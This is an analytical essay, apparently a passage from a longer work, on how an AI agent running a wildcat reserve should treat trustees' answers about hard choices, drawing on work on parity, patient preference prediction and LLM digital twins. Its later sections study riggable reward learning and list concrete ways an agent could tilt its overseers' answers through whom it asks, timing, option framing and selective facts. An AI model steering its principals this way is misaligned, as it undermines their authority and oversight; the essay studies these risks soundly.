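The permission to toss a coin under deep uncertainty is too generous as it stands. Chang compares such uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, but an AI that doesn't know what the trustees meant can often find out more by reading the minutes. The ban on tossing a coin in hard choices is also disputed. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing one to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if the choice is hard in the technical sense. Chang and Wang would presumably both object to tossing a coin over the hybrids.

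When the interviewer in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) suggested that a machine would at least get the easy cases right, Chang compared the machine to well-meaning parents who choose your career, your city and your spouse. Even if none of their choices were bad, following them all would make you the person your parents wanted instead of one you had helped to make. The comparison is persuasive for careers and marriages, but less so for the reserve, where the trustees may not regard the fate of the hybrids as part of who they are.

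Chang is leading a project in Oxford to build software along these lines. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that would flag a hard choice between two candidates and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most. The committee's answer would decide the case and shape how the algorithm handled later ones. The team is also prototyping an app to guide people through their own hard choices. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can show whether the idea is workable but not whether it makes AI safer.

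The recruitment system also doesn't fit the theory well. If a commitment lasts only as long as people stand behind it, the software could keep basing recommendations on the committee's answer from March after the committee dropped that commitment in April. The designers could reduce this problem by storing each answer with its date and reasons, and asking the committee from time to time whether it still stands by the answer.

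### What is an answer worth if there was nothing to find out?

At equal weights, an answer about hybrids was worth 3.5 points to the AI, because it raised the expected payoff from 5.5 to 9. Asking still seems worthwhile if the trustees meant neither reading. But if an answer were valuable only for revealing what they meant, asking would be worth nothing in that case.

The value could come from information about a future decision, respect for the trustees' right to decide, accountability, or consistency across cases. The table tests each possibility by changing the situation.

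| Possible source of value | If the AI could already predict the reply with certainty | If the trustees answered by tossing a coin | If no similar case ever came up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a decision | None | Remains | Remains |
| The right to decide | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Accountability | Remains | Partly remains | Remains |
| Consistency | None | Remains | None |

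**Information about a decision.** As before, the AI can treat the weights as the probabilities that the trustees will choose each reading, which keeps the answer's value at 3.5 points. But the 5.5 points for acting without an answer are harder to interpret. If the trustees will eventually consider hybrids, 5.5 is the AI's forecast of how well its choice will do by their later verdict. Otherwise, it is an average over verdicts that nobody will reach. Treating the answer as information about a decision also makes asking worthless whenever the AI is sure of the reply, which would allow it to make a great many decisions on the trustees' behalf.

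A trustee might object that even if the AI correctly predicted what the trustees would choose, the choice was theirs to make. Cox (2026) describes a related dispute among lawyers over whether people have a right to a human decision. Those who favour machines offer what Cox calls the Better Decision Argument, that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. This argument is strong when one decision is better. But if replacing the hybrids and protecting them are on a par, neither is the better decision, so the argument gives no reason to take the choice away from the trustees.

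The AI could try adding this right to its sum. At a weight of 0.9 on ancestry, calling a trustees' meeting lost 0.2 points more than their answer gained. If being consulted were worth more than that to the trustees, the AI should call the meeting. But people don't usually treat a right as something a busy week can outweigh. The trustees would more naturally keep certain decisions for themselves, such as which cats the reserve exists to protect, and the AI would bring those to them whatever its forecast. They could also waive the right, in which case the AI would need to ask only once.

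**Accountability.** The gamekeepers and cat owners around the reserve may want somebody to answer for what happens there. Wang notes that choosing at random breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. If the trustees give a considered reply instead, they can explain and defend the decision, but only if they understood what they were deciding. If the chair just clicks "approve" on a phone, the neighbours have somebody to blame but not somebody who can explain the decision. Accountability can also be a burden. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome the gaps in responsibility that autonomous machines create. The trustees might be relieved not to have chosen which cats to give up, but the neighbours would have less reason to welcome such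 a gap.

An answer about one hybrid can help the AI treat the next one consistently. But the AI could be consistent without asking the trustees if it chose a reading at random and kept to it, as Williams's scoreboard requires. The trustees can also give a reason that extends to unfamiliar cases. If they say they care about cats living free, the AI can also work out what to do about a cat cloned from a museum skin and raised indoors.

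Chang doesn't want hard choices to force consistency on anyone. Suppose the trustees choose the replacement plan with a vet, change their minds and protect the hybrids, then change back after the vet has taken another job. They end up with the replacement plan without a vet, one point worse on both readings than the plan they started with. Chang calls such a loss "normative leakage" and considers it rationally permissible, because people need room to change direction in life. This is plausible for someone who gives up banking for design and later returns to banking without the old bonus. But the trustees' changes of mind would affect the cats, the donors and the neighbours, who have good reason to want more stability.

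Treating an answer as information about a future decision makes the best sense of the arithmetic, and the AI can keep using that arithmetic to choose between questions. But this doesn't explain why the trustees' answer should be final. It should be final because they have the right to decide, and their neighbours have an interest in the trustees using that right because the trustees are accountable.

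### Could the AI make the commitment itself?

Wang argues that an AI that recognised a hard choice couldn't settle it by itself in the way a person can, and calls this the Resolution Problem. Suppose the AI's scoring models give the hybrids conflicting scores, and it correctly concludes that the choice is hard. It could toss a coin or discard all but one of the models, but that would only select an option. Wang uses "resolve" only for coming to prefer an option through deliberation, without any new information. Sartre's student could do this by rethinking what he cared about most, and would partly remake himself in doing so. According to Wang, no known technology lets an AI revise its objectives as people do. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but within a learning process that people designed for human purposes.

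Wang offers this as an expert judgement, not a proof, and it looks weaker for language models than for software that picks a car's path. A language model can start out undecided, write several pages about what matters, end up favouring the hybrids, and follow that conclusion in later work if it keeps a note of it. Wang would probably say the model is still only playing a decision-maker. The disagreement is then about whether the model has any concerns of its own to revise, which its behaviour may not reveal.

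Wang isn't sure we should let AI systems resolve hard choices, even if they could. An AI that can revise its objectives might revise them in ways we don't want, and its decisions might become harder to explain. People may also want to keep some trade-offs for themselves. The case for letting AI systems decide depends on whether there are decisions where nobody has time to consult a person and a coin toss would be wrong. We would have another reason if we came to hold AI systems accountable for their choices, but Wang notes that most philosophers seem sceptical of that idea.

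In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren make an objection that would remain even if the technology improved. A person's promises and commitments create reasons, partly because people have an authority over their own lives that others should respect. A robot may do one thing instead of another, but it has no such authority, so its choice creates no reasons.

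They also doubt that a robot's designers could make the commitment in advance. A designer could program the AI always to choose protection over replacement, but the AI wouldn't recognise that choice as hard. It could still face a new hard choice, perhaps between protection and a much improved replacement plan. The designer may also lack the standing to decide. Nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting, and someone who builds a faulty voting machine affects the election but has no authority to decide it. Users do have the standing, so a delivery robot could stop and phone its owner, but this would make it less autonomous. That would matter much less on the reserve, where there is no hurry.

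Laitinen and Sahlgren mention a simpler approach, treating every option in a hard choice as good enough and tossing a coin. They think it deserves further study, partly because creating new reasons may only shift the difficulty to the next choice. A coin toss would suit a robot choosing between two delivery routes, but for the hybrids it would leave out the people whose decision it is.

The best reply to both papers is that the AI may not need a power to commit, because the trustees could give it some of their authority. They might write, "If we are evenly split, you decide." An arbitrator's award binds two companies because they agreed to accept it, whether or not the arbitrator cares about their business. On Hart's account, the AI's ruling on hybrids could bind in the same way. The trustees would remain answerable for delegating the decision, and they could take it back.

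Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a 2025 talk in which Chang argued that a machine can predict how people would commit, but that its values will diverge from theirs if they never actually commit. Chang would therefore still see something missing from delegation, because it would settle what happens to the hybrids without the trustees having decided what sort of reserve they want to run. This seems a good reason for a person not to delegate the choice of a spouse. Some boards would feel the same about their reserve, and others would be glad to have the matter off the agenda.

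### Which answers would be mistakes?

If the trustees' authority comes from their office and has limits, the AI shouldn't treat everything they say about wildcats in the same way.

| The trustees reply | What the reply is | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Protect the hybrids" or "Replace them" | A decision | Follow it |
| "A cat with 70 per cent wildcat ancestry counts, but an otherwise identical one with 80 per cent doesn't" | A mistake about meaning | Point out the inconsistency |
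| "The village's pet cats count too" | A new goal | Check that they want to change the instruction |
| "Replace the hybrids, because they can't survive a Highland winter" | A decision based on a false belief | Tell them that the hybrids have survived several, and ask again |
| "We always meant to preserve a bloodline" | A report, which could be false | Compare it with the minutes |
| "Do nothing" | A poor choice on either reading | Explain that restoring habitat does better on both |
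| "Hybrids count, so the neighbours mustn't shoot them" | A claim beyond their authority | Tell them that the law decides this |

The reply about Highland winters is the easiest to mishandle. Replacing the hybrids is within the trustees' power, so an AI that checked only whether the reply was admissible would start setting traps. But the reason they gave is false, and the AI should tell them so before doing anything irreversible. If they still want the hybrids replaced, for the sake of ancestry, that is a decision and the AI should follow it.

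If the minutes contradict the trustees' claim about the bloodline, the trustees are wrong about the past, but they may still want to preserve a bloodline now. The AI can tell them what is in the minutes and ask whether they want to adopt that aim from today.

A reply can also be a real decision and still be a bad one. Dworkin gave the example of a sergeant ordered to pick any five men for a patrol. Any five would satisfy the order, but we can still say that he chose stupidly. If the trustees give up the hybrids because the chair finds their stripes untidy, they haven't misread their own instruction, but the AI can tell them that this is a poor reason for a permanent step and ask them to think again.

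## Can a predicted answer or an old one replace asking?

An AI that has read ten years of the trustees' minutes and emails might be able to predict how they would vote on the hybrids. It might also find that they answered a similar question last spring. Either way, it could save them the trouble of answering now.

Predicting the answer is a sound substitute for asking when the answer would report a fact. Suppose the trustees founded the reserve to preserve a bloodline and never wrote that down. Their reply would be evidence of what they meant, and so is a forecast of their reply. At equal weights, a definite answer brings the AI's expected payoff to 9 points. A forecast that is right with probability p brings it to 9p if p is at least two-thirds, so asking as well adds 9(1 − p). If asking deducts 1 point, the AI can rely on a forecast that is right more than about 89 per cent of the time.

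If the trustees have never decided, their answer settles the matter, but a forecast of it doesn't. A clerk who correctly predicts all of a judge's rulings still hasn't ruled on anything. The AI can use the forecast to prepare, perhaps by ordering pens, but the trustees still haven't chosen which cats to keep.

### Patients who can't answer

Doctors and ethicists have argued about predicted answers for years. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would want doctors to keep her alive with artificial nutrition. In many countries, whoever decides for such a patient must follow the principle of substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this principle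 into a question about what the patient would have decided, which is the only part a prediction can help with, and a claim that doing the same is right.

Surrogates, the people who decide for patients, are not very good at predicting what those patients want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

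Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "drug" would have been right slightly more often.

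Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A model would then estimate what a particular patient would probably want. In an example from *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a doctor enters the details of a well-educated 70-year-old man with severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia, and the computer predicts from the preferences of similar people whether he would want antibiotics.

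In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised version of patient preference prediction. They would train a language model further on material about the individual patient, such as emails, health records and interviews. They haven't finished a prototype, but other researchers have built something similar with different machine-learning methods. Its predictions were correct up to 70.6 per cent of the time, about as often as relatives' predictions are.

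### The objection from autonomy

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal say that it threatens the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that decisions should reflect the patient's own values instead of broad correlations with race, age or social position. Basing predictions on personal data largely answers that complaint, but a deeper one depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* distinguishes two meanings. If autonomy is authenticity, a decision respects patients when it fits their preferences, so an accurate predictor helps. If it is sovereignty, patients have to weigh the options and decide for themselves, and no predictor can do that for them. The paper adds that relatives' guesses would then be equally pointless.

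This is a good reply in a hospital, where the patient can't decide and somebody must. It doesn't work on the reserve, because the AI can phone the trustees, who can still decide for themselves. Earp and colleagues rest much of their case on how poor the existing alternatives are for patients who can't speak. The comparable case for the AI is the moorland fire at night, when a forecast of the trustees' wishes is better than nothing.

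Some critics also object that a language model wouldn't understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know whether Grandpa would want treatment in a coma even if we don't know why. That seems right if Grandpa had made up his mind, but if he hadn't, his reasons are most of the evidence we have. Earp and colleagues suggest that a model could point to evidence for its prediction, such as an old email, for people to assess. The AI could likewise attach the relevant minutes to its forecast.

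People also disagree about what to predict. A patient might refuse an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues would predict the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it. This is reasonable when the patient is unconscious. But an AI that treated the trustees this way could set aside a reply they had given because it didn't fit their values.

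Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from their commentators that suits the reserve better. A predictor could fill in an advance directive, a patient's written instructions for future treatment, while the patient can still correct it. Similarly, the AI could draft answers about sick kittens, cloned cats and hybrids from the next glen, and the trustees could edit and approve them at their annual meeting. If the trustees read the answers, their approval would turn the AI's predictions into decisions.

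### Language models that imitate particular people

The largest gains in prediction have come from giving a model a lot of information about one person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on social attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 played each person and predicted their answers to 150 of the survey questions without having seen those answers.

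| Source of the prediction | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3 |
| Claude, given demographic details | 60.4 |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4 |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, given the same information | 75.2 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5 |

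Given the interview and survey, Claude predicted people's answers about 92 per cent as well as people repeated them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a similar result for simulations built from more than 500 answers per person. The simulations were right 71.7 per cent of the time, which is about 88 per cent of the rate at which people gave the same answer when retested.

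Raw accuracy and accuracy relative to people's own consistency are easy to confuse. An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. Earp and colleagues explain this too, but then say that 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than that of most human surrogates. If people repeat about 80 per cent of their answers, 85 per cent of that is 68 per cent, the same as the figure for relatives, though the two figures come from different questions.

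Personal data doesn't always help. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used a score that gives credit for near misses. Simulations built from each person's many survey answers scored 0.748, those built from demographics alone scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Park and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their newer model. Given the interview and survey, it agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a demographic stereotype of that person 69 per cent of the time. After collecting the data, three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations.

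### When the person had no settled view

None of these studies separated questions on which people had a settled view from questions on which they didn't, so the evidence is indirect. Park and colleagues found that the groups whose answers changed most over two weeks, such as people who hadn't finished high school, were also the hardest to predict. People changed their choices especially often in games played for real money, repeating the same choice only 53 per cent of the time. In those games, no version of Claude predicted choices better than assuming everybody would make the average choice. This could be because people had no settled view, but Claude also tended to make its players more self-interested than real ones.

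Polls show a similar pattern. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated voters came within about 2 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A question about hybrid wildcats would count as less prominent.

A simulation may also hide that somebody is undecided. When Park and colleagues ran the same simulations twice, the simulations gave the same answer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the real people. A simulation of a trustee who wavers between ancestry and way of life could therefore choose the same one every time the AI checked. A simulated board might also be too united. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated survey respondents make some answers look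 nearly universal. If the minutes support both readings, the AI may handle them badly, since *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that models fail to reason over conflicting evidence about a person's opinions.

Getting probabilities from the simulation would help. Park and colleagues had Claude estimate how likely each answer was for 200 participants, and its estimates were well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70 per cent likely came up about 70 per cent of the time. If the AI's forecast for the trustees is close to even, the AI should ask them, whether it lacks information or they have no view. But a lopsided forecast doesn't show that they have a view, because it may only predict how they would react to the question as the AI worded it.

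### When an old answer covers a new case

An answer from last year has an advantage over a predicted one because the trustees actually gave it, but it is hard to decide what that answer was about. Suppose in March they told the AI to protect the reserve's hybrids, which have about 40 per cent wildcat ancestry, "because they live free in the glens".

| New case | Does the March answer cover it? |
|---|---|
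| Another litter of the same hybrids | Yes |
| A free-living cat with 10 per cent wildcat ancestry | Perhaps. The reason applies, but the trustees may not have meant to include cats that are nearly domestic |
| A hybrid that a neighbour raised in a shed | No. The reason doesn't apply |
| Hybrids with a disease that could kill captive-bred wildcats nearby | Not safely. The reason applies, but the trustees never weighed this danger |

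Courts that follow precedent have the same problem, and treat the reason for a decision as binding rather than everything the judge said. The AI should therefore store the trustees' reason with their answer. If they gave no reason, it should extend the answer only to cases that match the original in every way the trustees are likely to care about.

Advance directives show how often old answers are inadequate. They may not cover the situation the patient ends up in, and Earp and colleagues note that some are many years old by the time anyone uses them.

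How quickly an answer goes out of date depends on what it did. If it reported what the trustees wanted, it is evidence that gets weaker as they change. Suppose they chose ancestry, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that they switch to way of life. If x is the chance that they have switched by now, asking again is worth 8x points. If asking also takes away 1 point, the AI should ask again once x passes one in eight, which takes a little over two and a half years. It should ask sooner before releasing captive-bred cats. If a mistaken release scores −10 instead of 0, asking again is worth 18x points, and the AI should do so after little more than a year.

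A ruling doesn't fade in this way. A club's rule from 2019 still binds its members even if most of them would now vote against it. Suppose the AI can't reach the trustees and thinks there is an even chance that they have changed their minds. If their old answer is only evidence, the AI should go back to restoring habitat, which is worth 5.5 points against 5 for replacing the hybrids. If it was a ruling, the AI should carry on with the replacement plan. Carrying on seems better for steps that the trustees can reverse, since otherwise the AI could escape any instruction by doubting that they still meant it. The AI should delay irreversible steps until it can reach the trustees, unless waiting would do more harm.

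### Changing the answer

The trustees can withdraw an answer whenever they like, without giving the AI a reason. Similarly, under the law, a principal can generally end a human agent's authority at any time, but remains bound by what the agent properly did before hearing about it. The AI may point out that the new answer contradicts the one from March, but it shouldn't use the March answer to overrule the trustees.

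This problem is harder in medicine, because a patient who wrote a directive may later lose the capacity to revise it. Even then, Earp and colleagues say, the patient's present wishes may deserve consideration in their own right. The trustees can still think the matter through, so their latest answer should override earlier ones.

The change has to come from the board. If a hybrid kills one trustee's hens and he texts the AI to get rid of all the hybrids, the AI should tell the other trustees and wait. The trustees could also guard against haste by ruling that any reversal needs two votes a month apart, and the AI should enforce that rule until they repeal it by the same procedure. Other people may have relied on the old answer. If a neighbour paid to neuter her tomcats because the reserve was going to release captive-bred wildcats, the trustees can still cancel the release, but the AI should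 remind them that they may owe her something.

### When the AI has already acted

Suppose the AI neutered every hybrid on the reserve on the basis that ancestry is what counts, and the trustees now decide that way of life counts instead. If the trustees had told the AI to go by ancestry and it had no sign that they were reconsidering, it did what they authorised, and they are answerable for it. If it acted on a forecast of their answer, nobody with the right to decide had decided, even if the forecast was correct, and whoever let the AI act on forecasts is answerable for the result.

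The new answer also applies to different options. The hybrids can live out their lives in the glens, but they can't breed, so protecting them is no longer worth 8 points. The AI should stop any neutering still under way and tell the trustees what they can still save, such as fertile hybrids in the next glen.

If the trustees turn out to be pleased, that doesn't show a forecast was right. Earp and colleagues make a similar point about patients who recover. A patient's answer afterwards may differ from the one they would have given before, because the illness or its treatment can change people.

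The AI can do the permanent work in stages so that less is lost if people change their minds. If it is acting on an answer from two years ago, it could first freeze tissue from the hybrids, and it could leave one glen until last.

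## How could an agent steer the answer it receives?

The AI valued the trustees' answer by averaging the 10 points it could score if they chose ancestry (P1) and the 8 it could score if they chose way of life (P2), which gave 9 at equal weights. This calculation treated the chance of each answer as fixed, but the AI chooses how to word the question. If its wording raised the chance of hearing "ancestry" from 50 to 70 per cent, the average would rise to 9.4. An agent built to maximise this number therefore has a reason to prefer one answer. That reason comes from scoring the agent by whatever goal it ends up with, not from anything about cats, just as students who could choose their own exam would have a reason to pick an easy one.

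The direction of the incentive depends on where each reading's scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 5 points to every score on P2 preserves the order of the options and the gaps between them, so the best way to protect cats that live wild stays the same. But the answer "way of life" is now worth 13 points to the AI, so the AI prefers to receive it. An agent that can influence which reading applies will compare points across readings, whether or not the comparison is meaningful.

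### Which parent does the child ask?

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out what happens when an agent learns its reward function while already acting on it. Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either parent, and the first answer settles the goal. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the child gets 10 if the goal turns out to be banking and 1 if it is medicine.

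A learning process, in their terms, is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent also starts with beliefs about what its world is like, which in this case means what each parent would answer. A policy π is its plan for what to do in each situation. Before it acts, the agent can work out the average reward function it should expect to end up with under a given policy:

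Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R,

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The process is riggable if this average depends on the policy, and unriggable if it is the same for every policy, both at the start and after any partial history. A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control fix the goal, so that the agent's observations are only evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a way the world might be, that means

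P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. The child's rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are as likely to say either | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | Uninfluenceable |
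| Each parent is as likely to say either, independently | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100 per cent | 0 per cent | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child can learn their shared view by asking either one. But if they disagree and the child knows what each thinks, choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing the career.

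The middle row needs a short proof. Suppose some fact about the family fixed the right career. When the mother says "banker", the rule makes banking right for certain, so banking must be right in every family where she would say so, including those where the father would say "doctor". But if the child had asked the father in one of those families, the rule would have made medicine right for certain. Banking and medicine can't both be right, so there is no such fact. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that the agent's choice has no effect on the goal on average in an unriggable process, and no effect in any individual case in an uninfluenceable one.

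The reserve could be in any of these positions too. If all the trustees already want the same thing, the AI can phone any of them to find out what that is. If it knows that the chair favours ancestry and the treasurer favours way of life, and either of them can settle the matter, it can choose its own goal by choosing which of them to phone.

Learning can be uninfluenceable only if there is already a fact about what the goal means, and when a goal is indeterminate there isn't one. Armstrong and colleagues think a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Trustees who make up their minds about hybrids because the AI asked them are part of such a process.

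### A reversal that leaves the averages alone

An agent can have reason to manipulate a process even if the process is unriggable, meaning that the agent can't make any goal more likely. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that changes its goal to a win for the other side. Whether or not it presses the switch, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the switch because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

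Suppose the reserve's captive breeders are equally likely to have a good or a bad year. The trustees plan to go by ancestry after a bad year, when the bloodline most needs help, and by way of life after a good one. Going by ancestry means replacing the hybrids, which scores 10 after a good year but only 6 after a bad one. Going by way of life means protecting them, which scores 8 either way. The AI can expect an average of 7 points under the trustees' plan, but 9 if it talks them into the opposite plan. They would still choose ancestry half the time, so counting their answers would not reveal the AI's influence.

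Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour, provided we allow a large enough set of possible worlds. However, the goals in the new process can be very strange. For the independent parents, in one version, if both would answer "banker", the right goal is one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical one. The mathematics can therefore treat the agent as discovering a fact, but nobody would recognise that fact as what they wanted.

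### Paying to hear the easier answer

A riggable process can also lead the agent to choose an action that is worse by the standards of every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 point whichever career is right. Asking the father would be better by the standards of banking (10 against 9) and also by the standards of medicine (1 against 0). The child still asks the mother, because her answer makes banking the standard and earns 9 points, while asking the father would make medicine the standard and earn only 1.

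Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does so if some other policy is guaranteed to give a higher reward on every reward function the agent might end up with. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable if and only if we can relabel its reward functions so that the best policy does. The relabelling has to preserve mixtures, so that a half-and-half mixture of two goals becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. For example, the relabelling could raise every score on one goal by a fixed amount.

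The theorem means that a change in how somebody wrote down the goals could make any riggable agent waste reward, not that every such agent already does. With the original payoffs, an AI choosing between the chair and the treasurer would give up almost 2 points to reach the chair, perhaps by leaving the traps unset for a month until she got back from holiday. If we added 2 points to every score on P2, the AI would give up nothing.

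Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the example with an agent that moves around a grid of 12 squares. Money (worth 10 to a banker) is just above its starting square, and a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) is just below. The father is one square away and the mother two. The agent loses 0.1 each turn. If it asks nobody, its goal stays an even mixture of the two careers. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared the standard agent with one whose goal was the career she would name, even if nobody asked her.

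| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Value for the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, then does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
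| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father, then does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say. But only an actual answer can change its goal, so it takes five turns to get one, even though the money is one step away. In the second, it avoids asking because it knows an answer would leave it with a goal worth little. It counts half of the banker's 10 points as its own, although by the correct standard the money is worth nothing. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and when they do, it collects the wrong thing.

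The first result is a failure only because the researchers had decided that the mother's view was correct before she gave it. If the child's career really were open until a parent spoke, the walk would not be wasted, and neither would asking trustees who have never considered hybrids. But an AI that counts only actual answers is following the standard agent's rule, so it could also learn to avoid an unwelcome answer. The payoffs on the reserve don't reward this, because restoring habitat without an answer is worth 5.5 points and being told "way of life" is worth 8. If replacing the hybrids scored 20 on ancestry, though, an AI that was sure the trustees would say "way of life" could replace the hybrids without asking and credit itself with 10 points, more than the 8 it would get by asking.

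These agents explicitly calculate the value of each policy. A language model usually doesn't do this when it asks a user a question, but training could still give it similar habits. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks to the user's satisfaction, they also reward any way of asking that leads users to choose tasks it can finish, even if the model doesn't plan to steer them.

### Where an agent can tilt a question

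An AI that writes to a board makes several decisions before anyone replies, whereas a child choosing which parent to ask makes only one. Each of the AI's decisions could tilt the board's answer, even if the AI says nothing false.

| What the AI decides | To hear "ancestry" | To hear "way of life" |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | The trustee who subscribes to the captive breeders' newsletter | The trustee who walks the glens every week |
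| When to ask | Just after the newsletter arrives | Just after a trail camera films hybrid kittens |
| Which options to list | Replace the hybrids, replace them and hire a vet, or protect them | Protect the hybrids, protect them and restore habitat, or replace them |
| Which facts to mention | None of the 19 cats trapped in a recent Scottish survey passed the genetic test | Hybrids may carry pieces of a wildcat genome that would otherwise have died out |

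The AI could also steer the answer through order and defaults, whose effects the experiments on preference construction measured. It also decides whether to ask at all. If it classifies the hybrids as routine pest control, the trustees never see the question.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. Presenting the two facts in the table is persuasion in this sense, since a trustee could look up either one. But the AI's choice of whom to ask gives the trustees no reason to inspect, and the one it calls may never find out that it passed over five colleagues.

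A rule against lying would help less on the reserve than it does elsewhere. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. Models permitted to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Models told to give only accurate information were far worse at promoting it. That makes sense if the accurate information is mostly on one side. With the hybrids, there is plenty of accurate information on both sides, so an honest AI could argue at length for either.

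Armstrong and colleagues mention an extreme case of a leading question, in which an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. Its reward depends indirectly on the user entering the right one, so it has a reason to tell the user the password. If the AI similarly supplied the trustees' answer about hybrids, they would have trouble noticing, because nobody has a correct answer to compare it with.

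### Who writes the options?

In Claude Code, the model writes both the question and the possible answers. According to Anthropic's developer guide, Claude can ask the user up to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. A company building an application on the tool displays the questions and returns the user's choices, but can't add its own questions. It can let users type a different answer, and the guide suggests adding an "Other" choice because Claude's options won't always cover what people want.

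Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how Claude came to ask users questions through a menu. Claude could already ask questions in ordinary text, but the team felt that answering them took too long. They first tried attaching the questions to Claude's plan for a task, which confused it. They then asked it to write the questions in a fixed format, which it did unreliably. The third attempt was a separate tool that shows the user a menu and stops work until they choose. This saves the user time, but partly because someone else has already thought of the alternatives.

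It is less certain whether the menu also shows the user which option Claude prefers. Anthropic's account of building the tool doesn't mention recommendations. However, an unofficial copy of the program's code, posted as *source dump of claude code*, contains an instruction to list any recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label. Builder Methods' *Clarifying Questions (AskUserQuestion tool) in Claude Code*, a lesson for programmers, also describes questions that come with recommendations and an explanation under each option. Together these sources make the practice likely, though neither is a statement from Anthropic. An open recommendation is probably the least worrying way for the menu to influence the user, who can see it and discount it but can't do the same for an option that Claude left out.

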